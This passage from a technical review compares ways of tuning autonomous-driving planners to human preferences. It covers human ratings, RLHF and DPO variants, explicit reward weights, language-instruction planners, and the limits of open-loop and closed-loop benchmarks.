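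Gemini's choices agreed with the human ratings only slightly better than simple rules did. The trajectories it picked from the original planner's 12 scored 7.30, compared with 7.23 for the trajectory the planner ranked most likely and 7.29 for the one in the middle of the group. The improvement after training must therefore come from combining many weak judgements, from better use of the imitation data, or from both.

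It is also unclear which human ratings the researchers used for imitation, since Waymo has published only those for the validation scenes. They say the ratings used for evaluation were held out. The planner's scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, because it had access to Waymo's internal training data and to detailed information about roads and traffic.

### Training towards a driving style or a set of rules

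Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to make a planner more aggressive. Their system, TrajHF, uses recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The researchers used cases where drivers took over from the automated system, for example because it was too conservative, to help find scenes where driving style matters. They collected 4,489 clips of driving labelled aggressive.

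Despite the paper's title, the reward does not come from people comparing trajectories. The planner generates eight trajectories and earns more reward for those closer to the human driver's path:

reward = −0.5 · (average deviation) − 0.5 · (deviation at the end)

Another part of the training discourages the planner from forgetting its original behaviour.

People compared plans only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators, who weren't told which planner had produced which plan, judged plans for 199 clips in which the original planner had clearly missed the intended style. They rated the reinforcement-learning version at least as good as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a version trained by ordinary imitation of the same clips. Ties count in favour of the new planner, so the share of clear wins was probably lower.

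Also, the annotators were judging how well each plan fitted an aggressive style, which doesn't show whether anyone would want to ride in the car. On ordinary clips, the reinforcement-learning version stayed closer to the human drivers on average than the original planner did, while the imitation version was further from them. However, the reinforcement-learning version's plans became less varied, which could be a disadvantage if a later stage has to choose among them for a different passenger.

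*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), combines scores with preferences. The planner, EMPlan, refines 256 standard trajectories and picks the one with the highest reward:

R = 0.1 · log(similarity to human driving) + 0.5 · log(no collision) + 0.5 · log(stays on drivable road) + 1.0 · log((5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12)

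Each quantity is a predicted score between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so good progress can't make up for an almost certain collision, though it could in an ordinary weighted sum.

In a second stage of training, the system labels individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Training then makes the desirable ones more likely than before, relative to a group of acceptable but mediocre trajectories, and the undesirable ones less likely. Together with further training on the reward, this raised the planner's score from 88.3 to 89.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a four-second plan while the surrounding traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording.

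The desirable and undesirable labels come from the same kind of rules that NAVSIM uses for scoring, plus similarity to human driving, not from preferences people expressed. The result therefore shows that the extra training helped the planner satisfy the rules, but not that people would like its driving more. It also shows that explicit weights and preference training can be used together, since engineers set the weights in R by hand.

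### What changes when the weights disappear

Suppose a passenger wants the car to leave larger gaps. With explicit weights, an engineer can raise one of them, and the planner will use the new value on every road where it measures the gap. With DPO, the engineer has to collect comparisons that involve gaps and retrain the network. The car may then leave larger gaps only in scenes like those in the comparisons, and the retraining may change other behavior, such as how readily the car overtakes.

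Another problem is that an individual passenger provides little data. A system like VL-DPO would have about 22,000 comparisons, 11 for each of Waymo's 2,037 training scenes, while a passenger might answer 20. Basic DPO also produces no posterior, so it has no measure of uncertainty for choosing the next question.

A manufacturer can also reuse explicit reward weights in a new planner that computes the same features. DPO builds the preferences into the old planner, which leaves no separate reward to inspect or reuse, though the manufacturer can keep the comparisons and repeat the training. The change in log probability scores trajectories within a scene, but calculating it requires the old network from both before and after DPO.

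A network trained on human ratings can respond to things that no engineer turned into a feature. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, for which a time to collision is hard to define. Rule-based scores also usually penalise leaving the road, although swerving partly off it may be the best way to avoid an accident. Raters can recognise this at once, and the network might learn to do so too. It may also learn misleading correlations, which are harder to spot without feature weights to inspect.

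Even without reward weights, a vehicle can still enforce hard safety limits by checking a network's plan against them and trying the next most likely plan if the first fails.

### Planners that take weights or instructions as input

A planner that uses a neural network can still have adjustable reward weights. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one network that takes as input four weights for the importance of aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, along with a camera view, the car's motion, the speed limit and the next point on the route. A separate reward for making progress and avoiding collisions is fixed, so a passenger can't turn it down.

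At the start of each training drive in the CARLA simulator, the system picks random weights that add up to 1. It also reuses recorded experience with different weights, so one drive can teach the network about several preferences. After training, changing the weights changes the driving immediately. The network must already have learned how to respond to the new weights, whereas an ordinary planner would search for the best trajectory under them.

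The researchers tested each weight at several levels, with 20 drives per level and random values for the other three weights. Raising the speed weight increased average speed, raising the aggressiveness weight increased acceleration, and raising the comfort weight reduced both average speed and jerk. The network therefore responded sensibly to many combinations of weights, not just a few preset styles.

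The seven fixed test routes covered roundabouts, tunnels and motorways, but they were in the same four simulated towns as the training drives, so the roads were less new than the weightings. The cars also ignored traffic lights. Somebody still has to find the right weights for each passenger, which comparisons could do if these four objectives cover what the passenger cares about. The objectives' labels alone are a poor guide to what they cover, since "aggressiveness" here rewards strong acceleration and quick turns, whereas the evaluation of TrajHF mainly looked for overtaking.

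Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, let passengers use ordinary language. During training, a language model such as GPT-5 reads an instruction like "I'm in a rush" and a description of the scene. It proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, as well as a preferred speed, a minimum time to collision and limits on steering and acceleration. Experts review these values. Reinforcement learning then teaches the driving network to follow the instruction by rewarding it accordingly:

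reward = w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort

The weights shape the training, but the finished network responds to the instruction directly. Engineers can still inspect what it was supposed to learn.

To test whether the changing weights matter, Wang and colleagues trained another version with weights fixed at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so that only the thresholds depended on the instruction. They ran both versions on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, where each action affects what happens next.

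| Average result | Fixed weights, aggressive | Fixed weights, conservative | Changing weights, aggressive | Changing weights, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Distance to the car in front (m) | 26.5 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 30.1 |
| Comfort score | 15.9 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Successful routes (%) | 71.0 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 71.6 |

Changing the weights produced much clearer differences between the conservative and aggressive styles. Most of the added difference came from slower, gentler driving after conservative instructions. Aggressive instructions reduced the success rate by about four percentage points, so hurrying for the passenger made the driving less safe or less reliable.

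The system also tries to match a person's usual driving. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. The network learned from 25 of these people how questionnaire answers relate to driving behaviour, so it could estimate the driving style of the other five from their questionnaires alone.

Wang and colleagues sorted all the drivers into groups with similar habits. They report results for two drivers used in training and two new ones, with three test routes for each of four kinds of scenario. The car's behaviour matched the right group on 11 of 12 routes (92%) for the familiar drivers and 10 of 12 (83%) for the new ones. Ten evaluators rated how similar the car's driving was to the person's, giving average scores of 8.7 and 8.3 out of 10 for the familiar drivers and 7.8 and 8.0 for the new ones.

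This is encouraging evidence of transfer to new people, but two people is a very small sample. The study also measured resemblance to each person's own driving, and many passengers in the 2017 simulator experiment wanted a more defensive style than their own.

A version of Surmann and colleagues' method, which uses explicit weights, did worse, matching the new drivers' groups on only 25% and 33% of the routes. But its weights came from a few driving statistics and it used a different driving network, so the gap doesn't show that a questionnaire represents people better than well-chosen weights would.

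### What open-loop ratings can't show

Waymo's raters see how each candidate trajectory would fit with the recorded movements of other road users, which stay the same for every candidate. If a trajectory merges into a narrow gap, the car behind continues as recorded, although a real driver might have braked to widen the gap or accelerated to close it. The ratings therefore provide little evidence of how well a planner negotiates with other drivers.

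As in the replayed Volkswagen drives, small errors also cannot build up. Yang and colleagues add that recordings contain few examples of recovering from such errors, so a planner trained on them may not have learned how to recover. Xu and colleagues acknowledge open-loop testing as a limitation and say that simulating realistic camera images for closed-loop tests would have taken too much computing power.

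Seo and Joa ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same driving model. The model writes a short explanation of the scene before planning, and they varied how strongly this explanation influenced the plan. In the open-loop test, the reward measured closeness to the recorded drive, not human ratings. In the closed-loop test, the simulator generated new camera images as the car moved, and a drive passed if the car caused no collision and stayed on the road.

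| Influence of the reasoning | Open-loop reward | Closed-loop drives passed, out of 300 | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| Half | −1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| Full (original model) | −1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at every planning step | −0.98 | 262 | 7 |

The open-loop reward was useful in that it picked the same best version as the closed-loop test. But it ranked the model without reasoning above the original, while the closed-loop test ranked the original higher. Each scene was driven once, so the difference of nine passes could partly be chance, though the collision counts give the same order as the passes.

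Results from different benchmarks can diverge much more. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a score of 90.5 on NAVSIM, close to the recorded human drivers' 94.8. On Bench2Drive, the same method successfully completed only 31% of routes. *AgentMoT* (2026) reached 85% on Bench2Drive, so much higher scores are possible. NAVSIM uses real recordings and Bench2Drive uses a simulator, so some of the gap may come from the different data rather than from closed-loop testing.

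Closed-loop benchmarks are also limited, because they mostly check whether the car arrives, obeys the rules and avoids collisions. A planner can pass every route and still drive in a way that passengers dislike. To find out whether passengers would dislike a planner's driving, researchers would need to have people compare complete closed-loop drives on roads not used in training.
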